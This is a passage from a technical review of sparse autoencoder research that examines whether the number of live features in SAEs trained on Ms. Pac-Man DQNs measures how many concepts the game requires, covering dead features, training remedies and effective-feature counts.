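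DuPlessie did not report γ, so nobody knows whether the networks fall in this range. The SAEs read ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so their average is above zero. This alone does not make γ large. If the input to each ReLU followed a normal distribution centred on zero, γ would be about 0.7. For γ to reach 3, the neurons' averages would have to be about three times their standard deviations, which would require many neurons to be active on nearly every screen. Measuring γ takes one pass over a sample of activations and does not require an SAE.

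### Fast and slow recovery during training

Dead features can revive during training. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training does not adjust its encoder weights, and its revival depends on changes elsewhere in the SAE. Simon and colleagues tracked revival in SAEs trained on artificial activations for up to two million steps and found that the two kinds of dead feature recover in different ways.

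Dead-by-TopK features recover quickly. Early in training, the features that point along the average activation learn to reconstruct it, which requires very large scores. Once they have learned to do this, their scores shrink, so the cutoff for the top k falls and other features begin to enter it. At γ = 20, recovery took about 200,000 steps. It took about as long with the bias frozen, so it does not depend on the bias.

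Dead-by-ReLU features recover only through changes in the bias b. The encoder receives x − b, so the constant part of a score is w · (μ − b), which shrinks as b approaches the average μ. These features never recovered when the bias was frozen, but when it was free to change, their number was still falling after two million steps at γ = 20.

The bias reaches the average slowly, and takes longer when γ is larger. When γ was 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of features were still dead.

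The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the effect of a small change to an encoder weight is multiplied by the size of the input, while the effect of a change to the bias is not, so the live features learn the average long before the bias does. Second, once they have learned it, little reconstruction error remains to push the bias further. To separate out the second effect, Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias at γ = 20. The bias then covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

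The fast recovery also kills some features. When the scores of live features shrink, some fall below zero and become dead-by-ReLU ("collateral death" in the paper). At γ = 20, one feature died this way for every two that revived. At γ = 30, the numbers were about equal, so the total number of dead features hardly changed even though many features switched between live and dead.

The bias has to move all the way to μ, the average activation, so the number of features that recover depends on the size of μ as well as on γ. Activations from AlphaFold3 and from layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and the SAEs trained on them both started with about 98% of their features dead. But the average activation was about 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of the AlphaFold3 SAE's features were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

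These results make it unlikely that a γ of 3 to 4.6 alone explains the Ms. Pac-Man counts. At those values most of the dead features would be dead-by-TopK, and in the artificial data such features revived within a few hundred thousand steps. If 70–85% of the features were still dead after training, γ may have been higher, the average activation may have been large in absolute terms, training may have been too short for recovery, or the features may have died for another reason.

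### What the auxiliary loss and mean-centring repair

The auxiliary loss AuxK, which Gao and colleagues used in their language-model SAEs, trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This gives some dead features a training signal, but dead-by-ReLU features still receive none because the auxiliary reconstruction also sets negative scores to zero. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK does not make the bias learn faster either.

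AuxK's benefit comes from preventing collateral death. While the threshold for entering the top k is falling, AuxK gives the dead-by-TopK features a training signal that helps them settle above zero. In the artificial data, this kept collateral death close to zero up to γ = 20. At γ = 30, there was as much collateral death with AuxK as without it, and most of the dead-by-ReLU features had been dead from the start.

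Mean-centring removes the constant part by setting the SAE's initial bias to the average activation. This makes μ − b zero, so every feature starts with scores that vary around zero. Simon and colleagues compared the methods on layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8. The standard SAE ended training with about 75% of its features dead. With AuxK the share levelled off at about 25%, and with mean-centring it stayed near zero throughout.

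The extra live features in ESM3 helped detect known biological concepts. The researchers counted how many of 187 concepts had at least one feature that detected them reliably. A standard SAE with 2,048 features covered 61, a mean-centred SAE of the same width covered 100, and a standard SAE with 8,192 features covered only 73. The standard SAEs' dead features were therefore not evidence that ESM3 represented no further concepts, since a different starting bias recovered many more from the same layer.

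The choice of centre can affect how many features start out dead. In four of the 19 models, a few inputs with extreme activations pull the average away from where most activations lie. For one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the average raised the initial share of dead features from 55% to 89%. Simon and colleagues recommend centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, which reduced that share to zero.

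### Activations that vary in only a few directions

For Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, mean-centring lowered the share of features that were initially dead from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. Features that happen to point along those directions have scores that vary widely, so they take the top k places on almost every input. The other features' scores hardly vary and never reach the top k.

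Whitening corrects the uneven variance by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It reduced the initial share of dead features to zero in every model tested. Simon and colleagues also applied increasing amounts of whitening to Evo1's activations and found that the share fell steadily, reaching zero at about 60% of full whitening. This is good evidence that the uneven variance was the cause.

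The table gives the initial share of dead features for seven of the models, each at the layer where centring left the most dead features. The second column gives the estimated number of directions the activations effectively use, as a percentage of the layer's dimensions. The estimate uses an entropy formula that gives little weight to directions with little variance.

| Model and layer | Directions in use | Untreated | Mean-centred | Whitened |
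|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (text), layer 2 | 37% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 (text), layer 11 | 46% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT (text), layer 5 | 38% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 (proteins) | 8% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| ESM3 (proteins), layer 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images), layer 1 | 0.12% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Evo1 (DNA), layer 14 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% | 0% |

After centring, a substantial share of features remained dead only where the activations used less than about 2% of the available directions. That would be about ten directions in a 512-neuron layer like the one DuPlessie studied.

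Training an SAE normally favors the directions with the most variance, because errors there are largest. The drawback of whitening is that it gives every direction equal weight, including those that may hold little but noise. A whitened SAE may therefore have more live features partly because it has more to reconstruct.

Features can also die during training even if none were dead at the start. Simon and colleagues describe this happening when the learning rate is too high or the pressure towards sparsity is too strong. In one mean-centred SAE trained on an image generator, the strongest sparsity penalty they tried killed about 80% of the features. The underlying network and the starting point were the same in runs where most features survived, so neither the average activation nor the number of directions in use can explain these deaths.

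### One network, many counts

A study of medical search shows how much SAE settings can change the number of dead features. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) wanted to explain why a search system retrieves a given document. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces to summarise whole texts, and counted a feature as dead if it activated on none of their training documents or queries. The results below are averages over three training runs for SAEs with 9,216 features, all trained on embeddings from the same unchanged Gemini model.

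| k | Auxiliary loss | Dead features | Dead share | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | no | 2,713 | 29.4% | 6,503 |
| 128 | no | 1,296 | 14.1% | 7,920 |
| 256 | no | 374 | 4.1% | 8,842 |
| 64 | yes | 38 | 0.4% | 9,178 |
| 128 | yes | 184 | 2.0% | 9,032 |

Without the auxiliary loss, quadrupling k cut the share of dead features from 29.4% to 4.1%. Bouchacourt and Brison chose some other training settings separately for each k, based on how well the SAE retrieved documents, so those settings may explain part of the difference. Chance does not plausibly explain it, because the 95% interval for the number of dead features at k = 64 was only ±156. The average activation is also an unlikely cause, because the SAEs' biases started at the geometric median.

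The auxiliary loss had an even larger effect. At k = 64 it revived about 2,700 features, but retrieval from the medical collection used for training was only about as good as before. Across five other collections, each tested at k = 64 and k = 128, retrieval was worse in three of the ten comparisons and about the same in the rest. Reviving features had uncovered more concepts in ESM3 but brought no measurable benefit here, so a higher live count does not guarantee a more useful description of the network.

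The formula for dead-by-TopK also implies that a larger k leaves fewer features dead, because features don't have to rank as high to be selected. For an untrained SAE with 2,048 features and γ = 4, raising k from 50 to 200 reduces the dead share from 82% to 59%. Raising the width to 8,192 while keeping k at 50 increases the dead share to 93%, but the number of live features also grows, from about 370 to about 610. Whether the live count for the same network is above or below the layer's 512 neurons therefore depends on the SAE's width.

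The way an SAE links its encoder and decoder also affects how many features die. Standard training lets the direction that detects a feature drift away from the direction that reconstructs it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prevent this by requiring the dot product of the two to equal 1 for every feature. They tested this on one layer each of two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In standard SAEs with about 4,000 features and no fixed k, roughly 20% of the features were dead. With the constraint, almost none were, and reconstruction improved. A stricter rule, which makes the two directions identical, also reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse.

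In the experiments on real networks, the number of concepts to find is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem by using artificial data. Their SAEs had 4,096 features, a quarter of the number built into the data, so the data contained more than enough for them to represent. Even so, some types of SAE had dead features. The Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct its input several times using progressively larger portions of its feature list, had the most. It had more dead features when only about 15 features were active per input than at other settings, and changing its auxiliary loss reduced their number. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, had none at any setting.

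Some of the features counted as dead in this experiment did activate occasionally, but not within the sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAEs had settled into poor solutions during training. The Matching Pursuit SAEs avoided dead features and reconstructed the artificial data well, but they did not learn its true features, so a lack of dead features does not guarantee a good solution.

The number of dead features thus depends on both the underlying network and the SAE, so a live count means little without the SAE's width, k, starting bias and training method. DuPlessie suggests that 400–550 live features may be optimal for Ms. Pac-Man, but with a larger k or an auxiliary loss, the same 24 networks might all have far more. The best players' range would then shift even though their play had not changed.

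DuPlessie's 24 SAEs shared their settings, but the networks they were trained on may have differed in γ, in the absolute size of their average activation, or in how many directions their activations used. Each of these can change the number of live features without changing the number of concepts a network represents, and training could affect them along with the network's score.

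## Whether the live count is the number of features a task needs

DuPlessie suggests that 400–550 live features may be the "true" number for Ms. Pac-Man. This assumes that the number of live features is the number of concepts in the network, and that the best networks have as many concepts as the game requires. In full, the argument has four premises.

1. The layer represents a definite number of concepts.
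2. The SAE has exactly one live feature for each of them.
3. The features left over die.
4. The best networks represent the concepts that the game requires and few others.

If all four held, the SAE of a good player would show how many concepts the game requires. DuPlessie writes only that the SAEs "may in some sense be capturing" such a number.

### A definite number of concepts

In the theory of superposition, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, so the number of concepts in a layer equals the number of these directions. Zhang and Wang (2026) base their method for evaluating SAEs on a similar idea in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They assume that each layer has an appropriate number of concepts and work out what goes wrong when an SAE has too few or too many features to match them one to one. A small network that plays a single game is more likely to have a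 definite number of concepts than a language model, because it has far fewer situations to tell apart.

The number of features a task needs depends on how finely one divides the concepts. Zhang and Wang define this number only for a stated level of detail, and they note that nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man network represents the player's horizontal position along one direction, with positive values to the right of the average and negative values to the left. A person might call this one concept, but an SAE whose activations cannot be negative needs two features for it.

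Some concepts do not fit on a line. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of weekday names, whose activations in GPT-2 form a circle. The circle takes up two dimensions and contains seven days, so the number of concepts could be counted as two or seven.

### One live feature for each concept

Feature 63 in DuPlessie's paper is a counterexample. It activates on 0.56% of screens, in two kinds of situation. In the more common one, it pushes the player up and to the right, towards the power-up in the top-right corner. In the other, it pushes the player to the right and away from the left, which may help to catch a ghost in the upper right while the power-up lasts. DuPlessie concludes that the feature combines two concepts and that the SAE has failed in this case.

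DuPlessie points out that most of the SAE's features are dead, so the merged feature cannot be explained in the usual way, by the SAE being too narrow to give each concept its own feature. The paper does not explain the merging. The dead features may have been unable to take over the second situation, because ordinary training does not adjust a feature that never activates. Or the two situations may be a single concept when described more coarsely, such as a prize within reach in the upper right.

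Several features can also share one concept. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a wider SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues tested whether wider SAEs only split features or also find new ones. They inserted features from wider SAEs into narrower ones, using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Some features reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the narrower SAE had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated what was already there. The extra live features of a wider SAE are therefore a mixture of new concepts and finer versions of old ones, and the live count includes both.

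Some features in the wider SAEs were combinations of features in the narrower ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent these with six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. It can also use nine features, one for each coloured shape, and a blue square then activates only one. Training that rewards sparsity favours the nine features. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of width is subjective, and they are unsure whether a unique and complete list of indivisible features exists.

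The Ms. Pac-Man features may be combinations too. Feature 748, for example, could combine a location (the bottom-right corner) with a game state (the power-up). Four corners and three game states would take seven features if represented separately, or twelve if combined.

Even SAEs of the same width learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. TopK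 SAEs, the type DuPlessie used, differed more from run to run than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although they compared only decoder directions. The features that rarely reappeared still covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests that the region is a property of the network, and that how an SAE divides it into features depends partly on the starting weights.

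These results concern which features an SAE learns, and the number of live features could still be stable. In Bouchacourt and Brison's experiments on medical search, the dead count varied little between training runs. But if SAEs learn different features and still have the same number of live ones, that number may come from the training method as much as from the network. DuPlessie trained one SAE for each network, so there is no estimate of how much the live counts would change with different starting weights.

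Live features can be far from the true concepts in artificial data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built 64-dimensional activations from 256 known directions and trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but under the best combination only 3.6% of the known directions had a feature of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The SAEs trained under that combination had 512 features, and about 120 were active on each input, although each input contained only about six concepts.

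Plascencia's criterion is strict, and the SAEs used a plain sparsity penalty without the later improvements. A looser criterion would not have changed the results much, since the typical best match had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

Better designs come closer, but their features are still imperfect detectors. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the best SAEs scored about 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the same activations, so the activations contained enough information for more accurate detection than the SAEs achieved.

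### How k changes what features mean

A TopK SAE must describe every input with at most k features, and this limit affects what the features come to represent. Suppose a layer represents "a ghost is near" with the direction (1, 0) and "a power-up is active" with the direction (0, 1). The possible inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, when both concepts are present, (1, 1), all equally common. The SAE has k = 1.

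With one feature for each concept, the SAE reconstructs the first two inputs perfectly. On the third it can keep only one feature and makes a squared error of 1, so its average error is 1/3. Adding a third feature pointing towards (1, 1) reduces the average error to zero. The best SAE with k = 1 therefore has three live features for two concepts. With k = 2, the two correct features are enough. A small k can raise the live count by making features for combinations of concepts useful, although it also tends to kill features by making the top k harder to reach.

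If no spare feature is available for a combination, the existing ones change direction instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five concepts, of which an average of two were active per input. They used an SAE that fixes the average number of active features per input across a batch, so the number need not be whole. With an average of 2, the SAE learned the five concepts correctly. With 1.8, it mixed them, even though it started from the correct solution. Features for concepts that often occurred with a particular concept took on some of its direction, and features for concepts that rarely occurred with it took on some of the opposite direction.

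A larger experiment had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 active per input. When the SAE could use only 5 features per input, every feature was a mixture of concepts. When it had to use 18, many features were correct but others were mixtures. Reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. With 5 features per input, the SAE with mixed features had an error of 2.73, while one built from the correct concepts had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong features when the SAE is allowed too few per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in common use have this fault.

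Nobody knows how many concepts are active on a typical Ms. Pac-Man screen, so k = 50 could be too low or too high. DuPlessie chose the settings partly for accuracy, which is a poor guide to the right k. A fixed k also has to suit both quiet and crowded screens. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the features active for two concepts together are the ones active for each concept alone. In artificial data with 70 concepts, this was nearly true of sufficiently wide SAEs. They point out that it cannot be true of a TopK SAE, because once k features are active, a new one can become active only by replacing another.

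k also sets how often live features activate. With L live features, the average live feature activates on 50/L of the screens. When L is below 500, this rate exceeds DuPlessie's upper limit for interpretable features, which is roughly 10%.

| Live features | Average activation rate | Fewest features that must exceed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.4% | 0 |
| 600 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 550 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 450 | 11.1% | 6 |
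| 400 | 12.5% | 12 |
| 300 | 16.7% | 23 |

The last column gives the extreme case in which those few features activate on every screen and all the others on exactly 10%. With a more even distribution, many more features would be above the limit. For example, if half of 450 live features activated on 1% of screens, the other half would have to activate on an average of about 21%.

The average does not describe a typical feature. DuPlessie's plot for one SAE shows many live features with moderate rates, and features 63 and 748 are both below 10%, so very active features must account for a large share of the 50 places. These features count as live, although by DuPlessie's standard they probably do not correspond to recognisable concepts. Features with rates below 0.1% also count as live and fail the same standard. An SAE with 450 live features therefore probably has fewer than 450 that each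 stand for one recognisable concept.

### Spare features and dead features

The idea of using dead features to judge the width of an SAE dates from 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested it on artificial activations in a post, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The data had twice as many true directions as dimensions. Dead features almost never appeared while the SAE had no more features than there were true directions. They began to appear when the width or the sparsity penalty became too large. Of the SAEs without dead features, the widest one with the strongest penalty was also among those that recovered the true directions best.

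This is good evidence for the premise in that setting, where the point at which features started to die would have helped show how many concepts there were. The three researchers also gave a reason to expect this. If several features represent the same concept, the sparsity penalty should eliminate all but the most accurate one.

The method then gave no clear answer for a real network. In a small language model with 256 dimensions, the researchers found no dead features even in their widest SAEs. They took this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition. In a later comment on the post, one of them regretted publishing the number, because many people had read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. DuPlessie's estimate uses the same reasoning as Conjecture's but takes many dead features as a sign of few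 concepts, and training can distort both estimates.

According to Zhang and Wang, if an SAE has more features than there are concepts, either the extra features are dead or several features represent the same concept. In the second case, the live count is higher than the number of concepts. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a 2023 post, looked for a stable set of features by checking which ones reappeared in wider SAEs. More than 90% did so at a width of 256, but less than 25% at a width of 4,096. The number of recurring features nevertheless kept rising, from at least 230 to somewhere below about 1,000.

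Features also die when many concepts are left to represent. In the earlier artificial-data experiment, SAEs with only a quarter as many features as there were concepts still had dead features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a theoretical reason. It derives the solution of a simplified SAE and gives an example in which some of the recovered features vanish completely, although the concepts are present in the data.

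The training method can greatly change the number of live features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), dead features reach 90% in very wide TopK SAEs without countermeasures, while Gao and colleagues' training method limited them to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. An SAE of that width would have 1.6 million live features if 90% were dead, compared with almost 15 million at 7%. The review treats the dead share as a measure of how much of the SAE is in use, and says separate evidence is needed to show that the live features match anything in the model. Because the training method and activation geometry both affect the live count, the premise that spare features die is the weakest of the four for the DQNs, whose SAEs had far larger dead shares than the number of concepts is known to explain.

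### What the best networks represent

An exact count of the concepts in a layer would still not measure how many the game requires. The argument for linking the two numbers is that a network can't act on a concept it doesn't represent, while unnecessary concepts interfere with useful ones in a layer of only 512 neurons. Networks with too few or too many concepts would then play worse. DuPlessie also offers a milder reading in the abstract, in which live features beyond a certain number neither help nor hurt. Performance would then plateau, and good players' live counts would have no upper limit, so those counts would not mark an optimum.

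The best of the 24 networks are also not very good players. DuPlessie reports that they often run into ghosts that are easy to avoid. Their concepts are therefore enough for about 2,400 points at most. A stronger player might need more concepts, or about the same number of better ones.

A layer can represent much that the task does not require. For example, one of the features in DuPlessie's earlier work activates when Ms. Pac-Man has already died. A network that has learned nothing can also have live features that people can interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) demonstrates this for language models, and Bricken and colleagues found the same with shuffled weights. The features in those networks reflect patterns in the input that remain after random processing, and none of them contributes to good performance.

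### Other explanations for the count

In the slides, DuPlessie asks whether only about 400 features are needed to play well, or whether weak superposition or a failure to generalise explains the count.

If the task needed only about 400 features, a well-trained SAE with 4,096 features should have about as many live ones as an SAE with 2,048. Nobody has tested this on the DQNs. The language-model results on splitting and recurring features make that outcome doubtful, although a simple game might behave differently. This account also doesn't explain why the networks with the most live features play badly, unless the extra concepts do harm.

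The suggestion about superposition is better supported. The layer is large for such a simple game, so the networks may have had little need to represent more concepts than the layer has neurons, and most of the SAEs had fewer than 512 live features. Individual neurons being hard to interpret does not rule it out, because a network could use perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons. But 512 is not a strict limit on the live count. Seven SAEs had at least that many live features, and a layer without superposition could have up to 1,024 if each direction needed one feature for positive values and another for negative ones. If the explanation is right, the live count reflects the size of the layer more than the game.

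A failure to generalise could mean that some features respond only to details of particular training games and so did not activate in the 2,500 games used for counting. Checking whether the same features activate on the training games would settle this. It could also mean that a method developed for language models works poorly on DQNs. Feature 63 and the high activation rates both fit the second meaning, which makes it the best supported of the three suggestions. It explains why so many features die, but it explains the relation with the score only if the SAEs fail to different degrees on good and bad players.

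### Present, used and needed

DuPlessie asked how many features are "needed", which a live count cannot show. A concept is present in a layer if one can detect it from the activations. The network uses the concept if changing it changes the network's output, and needs it if removing it lowers the score. A live feature is at most evidence of presence, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations without any information about the game or how later layers use those activations. In the later comment on the 2022 post, the same researcher gave this as the reason that SAEs probably miss the features most relevant to a network's function.

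DuPlessie also tested whether the network uses features 63 and 748. Removing feature 748 raises the values the network assigns to moves down and to the right, so the later layers respond to it. But a feature can affect the network's output without affecting the score. DuPlessie notes that in a vertical corridor, it doesn't matter whether the player pushes the joystick left or right. A feature that only changed which of those two moves the network chose would usually change nothing in the game.

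Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to measuring which features a task needs, using GPT-2, whose task is to predict the next token. They removed groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into the model and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing features that had reappeared in nearly every training run worsened predictions much more than removing four times as many features that had reappeared in almost none. They removed more features from the second group to compensate for its lower activity. Some live features therefore matter far less to performance than others, but a live count weights them all equally.

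Live features also differ in how active they are. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of all activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. An entropy-weighted count corrects for this unevenness but does not measure how many features a task needs, since a rarely active feature may matter a great deal when it does activate.

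The only direct test of need is to remove features and measure the game score, and even the resulting count would have to be interpreted with care. Suppose two features both respond to a nearby ghost, and either is enough to make the player turn away. Removing one at a time leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears necessary, even though removing both would severely lower the score. Removing feature 63 would remove two concepts at once if DuPlessie's reading is right. The network may also rely on information in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and removing features can't reveal this because no feature represents that information.

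## Feature counts and performance in other networks

DuPlessie's result comes from one game and one network design. If the number of live features reflects how well a network has learned its task, other networks should show a similar relationship. No other study seems to have plotted dead features against performance for a group of similar networks, so the evidence comes from studies with other aims. The closest is *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how many features a layer uses and measured how the estimate changed with the networks' training, size and task.

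### Weighting features by use

A live count treats a feature that activates on one input in a million the same as one that activates on one in ten. Bereska and colleagues weight each feature by its use instead. They add up its activation over all inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share p. They then compute the entropy of the shares,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is low when a few features account for most of the activation and high when many contribute evenly. The number of effective features is

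F = exp(H(p)).

Ecologists use the same formula to express the diversity of a habitat as a number of equally common species. F is n when n features have equal shares of the activation, and 1 when one feature accounts for all of it.

Suppose an SAE has four features whose activations over a sample add up to 60, 30, 10 and 0. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the dead feature adds nothing to the entropy:

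H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303 = 0.898.

F is therefore e^0.898, or 2.45, while the live count is 3. The table adds two more SAEs.

| Total activation of each feature | Live features | Effective features |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 60, 30, 10, 0 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.18 |

The last SAE has more live features than the second but fewer than half as many effective features, so ranking the same SAEs by live features and by effective features can give opposite orders.

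In real networks, F can be much smaller than the number of live features. Bereska and colleagues used an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 21,000 of the features activated on a sample of 20,000 texts, so 36% were dead, but F was only about 5,600. Elsewhere the paper gives F for the same layer as about 10,000 and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are less than half the number of live features.

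Nobody has published F for the Ms. Pac-Man SAEs, and it could also be far below their live counts. In the earlier example of an SAE with 450 live features, half activate on 1% of screens and the other half on about 21%. If all activations were equally strong, F would be about 270.

F has the advantage of depending less on sample size than the live count does. Suppose an SAE has 400 effective features, and a larger sample reveals one more live feature that accounts for a millionth of all activation. The live count rises by 1, but F rises by less than 0.01.

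Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. If F is larger than the number of neurons in the layer, they conclude that the layer uses superposition. This interpretation assumes that each feature contributes independently, and they acknowledge that features in real networks often don't.

### Tests with known answers

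To check the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks to pass 20 input features through five neurons and then restore them. Some networks received sparser inputs than others, which affected how many features each network kept. Because the networks were so simple, the researchers could use the weights to measure how strongly each one compressed its inputs, and they took this as a reference value. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activations and calculated F from the SAEs alone. The correlation between F and the reference values was 0.94.

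This is good evidence that F can rank such networks correctly, but weaker evidence that its absolute values are correct, because the correlation would be the same if every value were doubled.

Another test varied the width of the SAE from 32 to 1,024 features. The underlying network had 64 neurons and learned three small tasks, each requiring it to decide whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. F levelled off as the width grew when the sparsity penalty was adequate (0.1 or more), but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing across the whole range because the SAE kept splitting features into finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

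A count that levels off as the SAE gets wider is a better candidate for the "true" number of features than a count from one width. The Ms. Pac-Man study provides a count from only one width, and it is unknown whether F would level off for those networks. Bereska and colleagues think their method could work with TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, but they trained their own SAEs with a penalty.

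They conclude that F is a proxy for the complexity of a representation, not a literal count of features, and that comparisons between networks are valid only when the SAEs have identical settings. Even with identical settings, a large average activation, which Simon and colleagues identified as a cause of dead features, could also distort F. Features that point along this average would take up much of the total activation and make F smaller, regardless of how many concepts the network represents.

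### Effective features rise and fall with performance

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that a network can't rely on any single one. In the odd-or-even tasks, stronger dropout steadily lowered accuracy and F, with F falling by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons, which leaves less room for other features. Larger networks, which have more room, lost fewer features. The result resembles the left side of DuPlessie's curve, where networks with few live features play badly. But dropout can reduce accuracy in other ways, so the loss of features may not be the cause.

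In another experiment, by contrast, performance on new inputs improved as the number of effective features, F, fell. A small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. It trained on 40% of the possible pairs and at first memorised them. Later it suddenly began to answer the remaining pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking, and F dropped sharply at the same time. Bereska and colleagues think the network had replaced many memorised answers with a compact general rule. F also closely followed another estimate of the network's complexity, with a correlation of 0.91. Both results come from a single training run, and its 100 checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different moments in training) are not independent observations.

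The compression experiments bear most directly on how many features a task needs. Bereska and colleagues used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that reversed or sorted short sequences. Some had learned the task, while others had weights that a program generated from hand-written instructions. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The researchers then forced the activations through fewer and fewer dimensions. Once there were fewer dimensions than effective features, the effective feature count F fell along with the number of dimensions, and the models got worse and eventually failed.

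This gives some support to the idea that a task can require a particular number of features. Agreement between the learned and hand-written models suggests that the number depends more on the task than on how the network came to perform it. But the experiment found a minimum rather than an optimum, since the translated reversal model originally had 45 dimensions and the spare ones did no harm. These tasks are also unusual because they use most of their features on every input. Superposition needs sparse features, which probably explains why the models failed instead of packing their features more tightly. A Ms. Pac-Man network may be better able to use superposition, because many situations in the game are rare.

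Adversarial training can raise or lower F. It trains an image classifier on images with small changes designed to mislead it, which makes the classifier harder to fool. Earlier researchers had predicted that adversarial training would always reduce superposition, because attackers can exploit interference between features. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on networks of many sizes, comparing each with a network of the same design trained on ordinary images.

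The result depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. F rose to as much as double when the classifier had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with only eight hidden units lost effective features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. The researchers argue that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one without it has to drop some.

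With three classes, mild adversarial training raised F and stronger adversarial training lowered it. This inverted U describes how the number of features varies with the strength of the training. It is not evidence for DuPlessie's curve, which relates performance to the number of features.

F has no consistent relation to performance because it measures only how a layer distributes its activity. A network can have many effective features because it has learned many useful concepts or memorised many separate answers. It can have few because it has found a simple rule, keeps several copies of each feature, or has learned very little.

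The same ambiguity could produce a hump like the one for Ms. Pac-Man. Some weak players might have few live features because they learned little, and others might have many because they learned many special cases. The experiments on effective features do not test this explanation, because in each one the researchers deliberately changed something, such as the dropout rate. The 24 DQNs had the same design and training length, and nobody knows why some learned to play better.

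### Counts during a model's training

Checkpoints of a single language model are well suited to comparing feature counts with performance, because they share an architecture and later ones generally perform better. Several groups have trained SAEs on such checkpoints, mostly to study what kinds of features develop.

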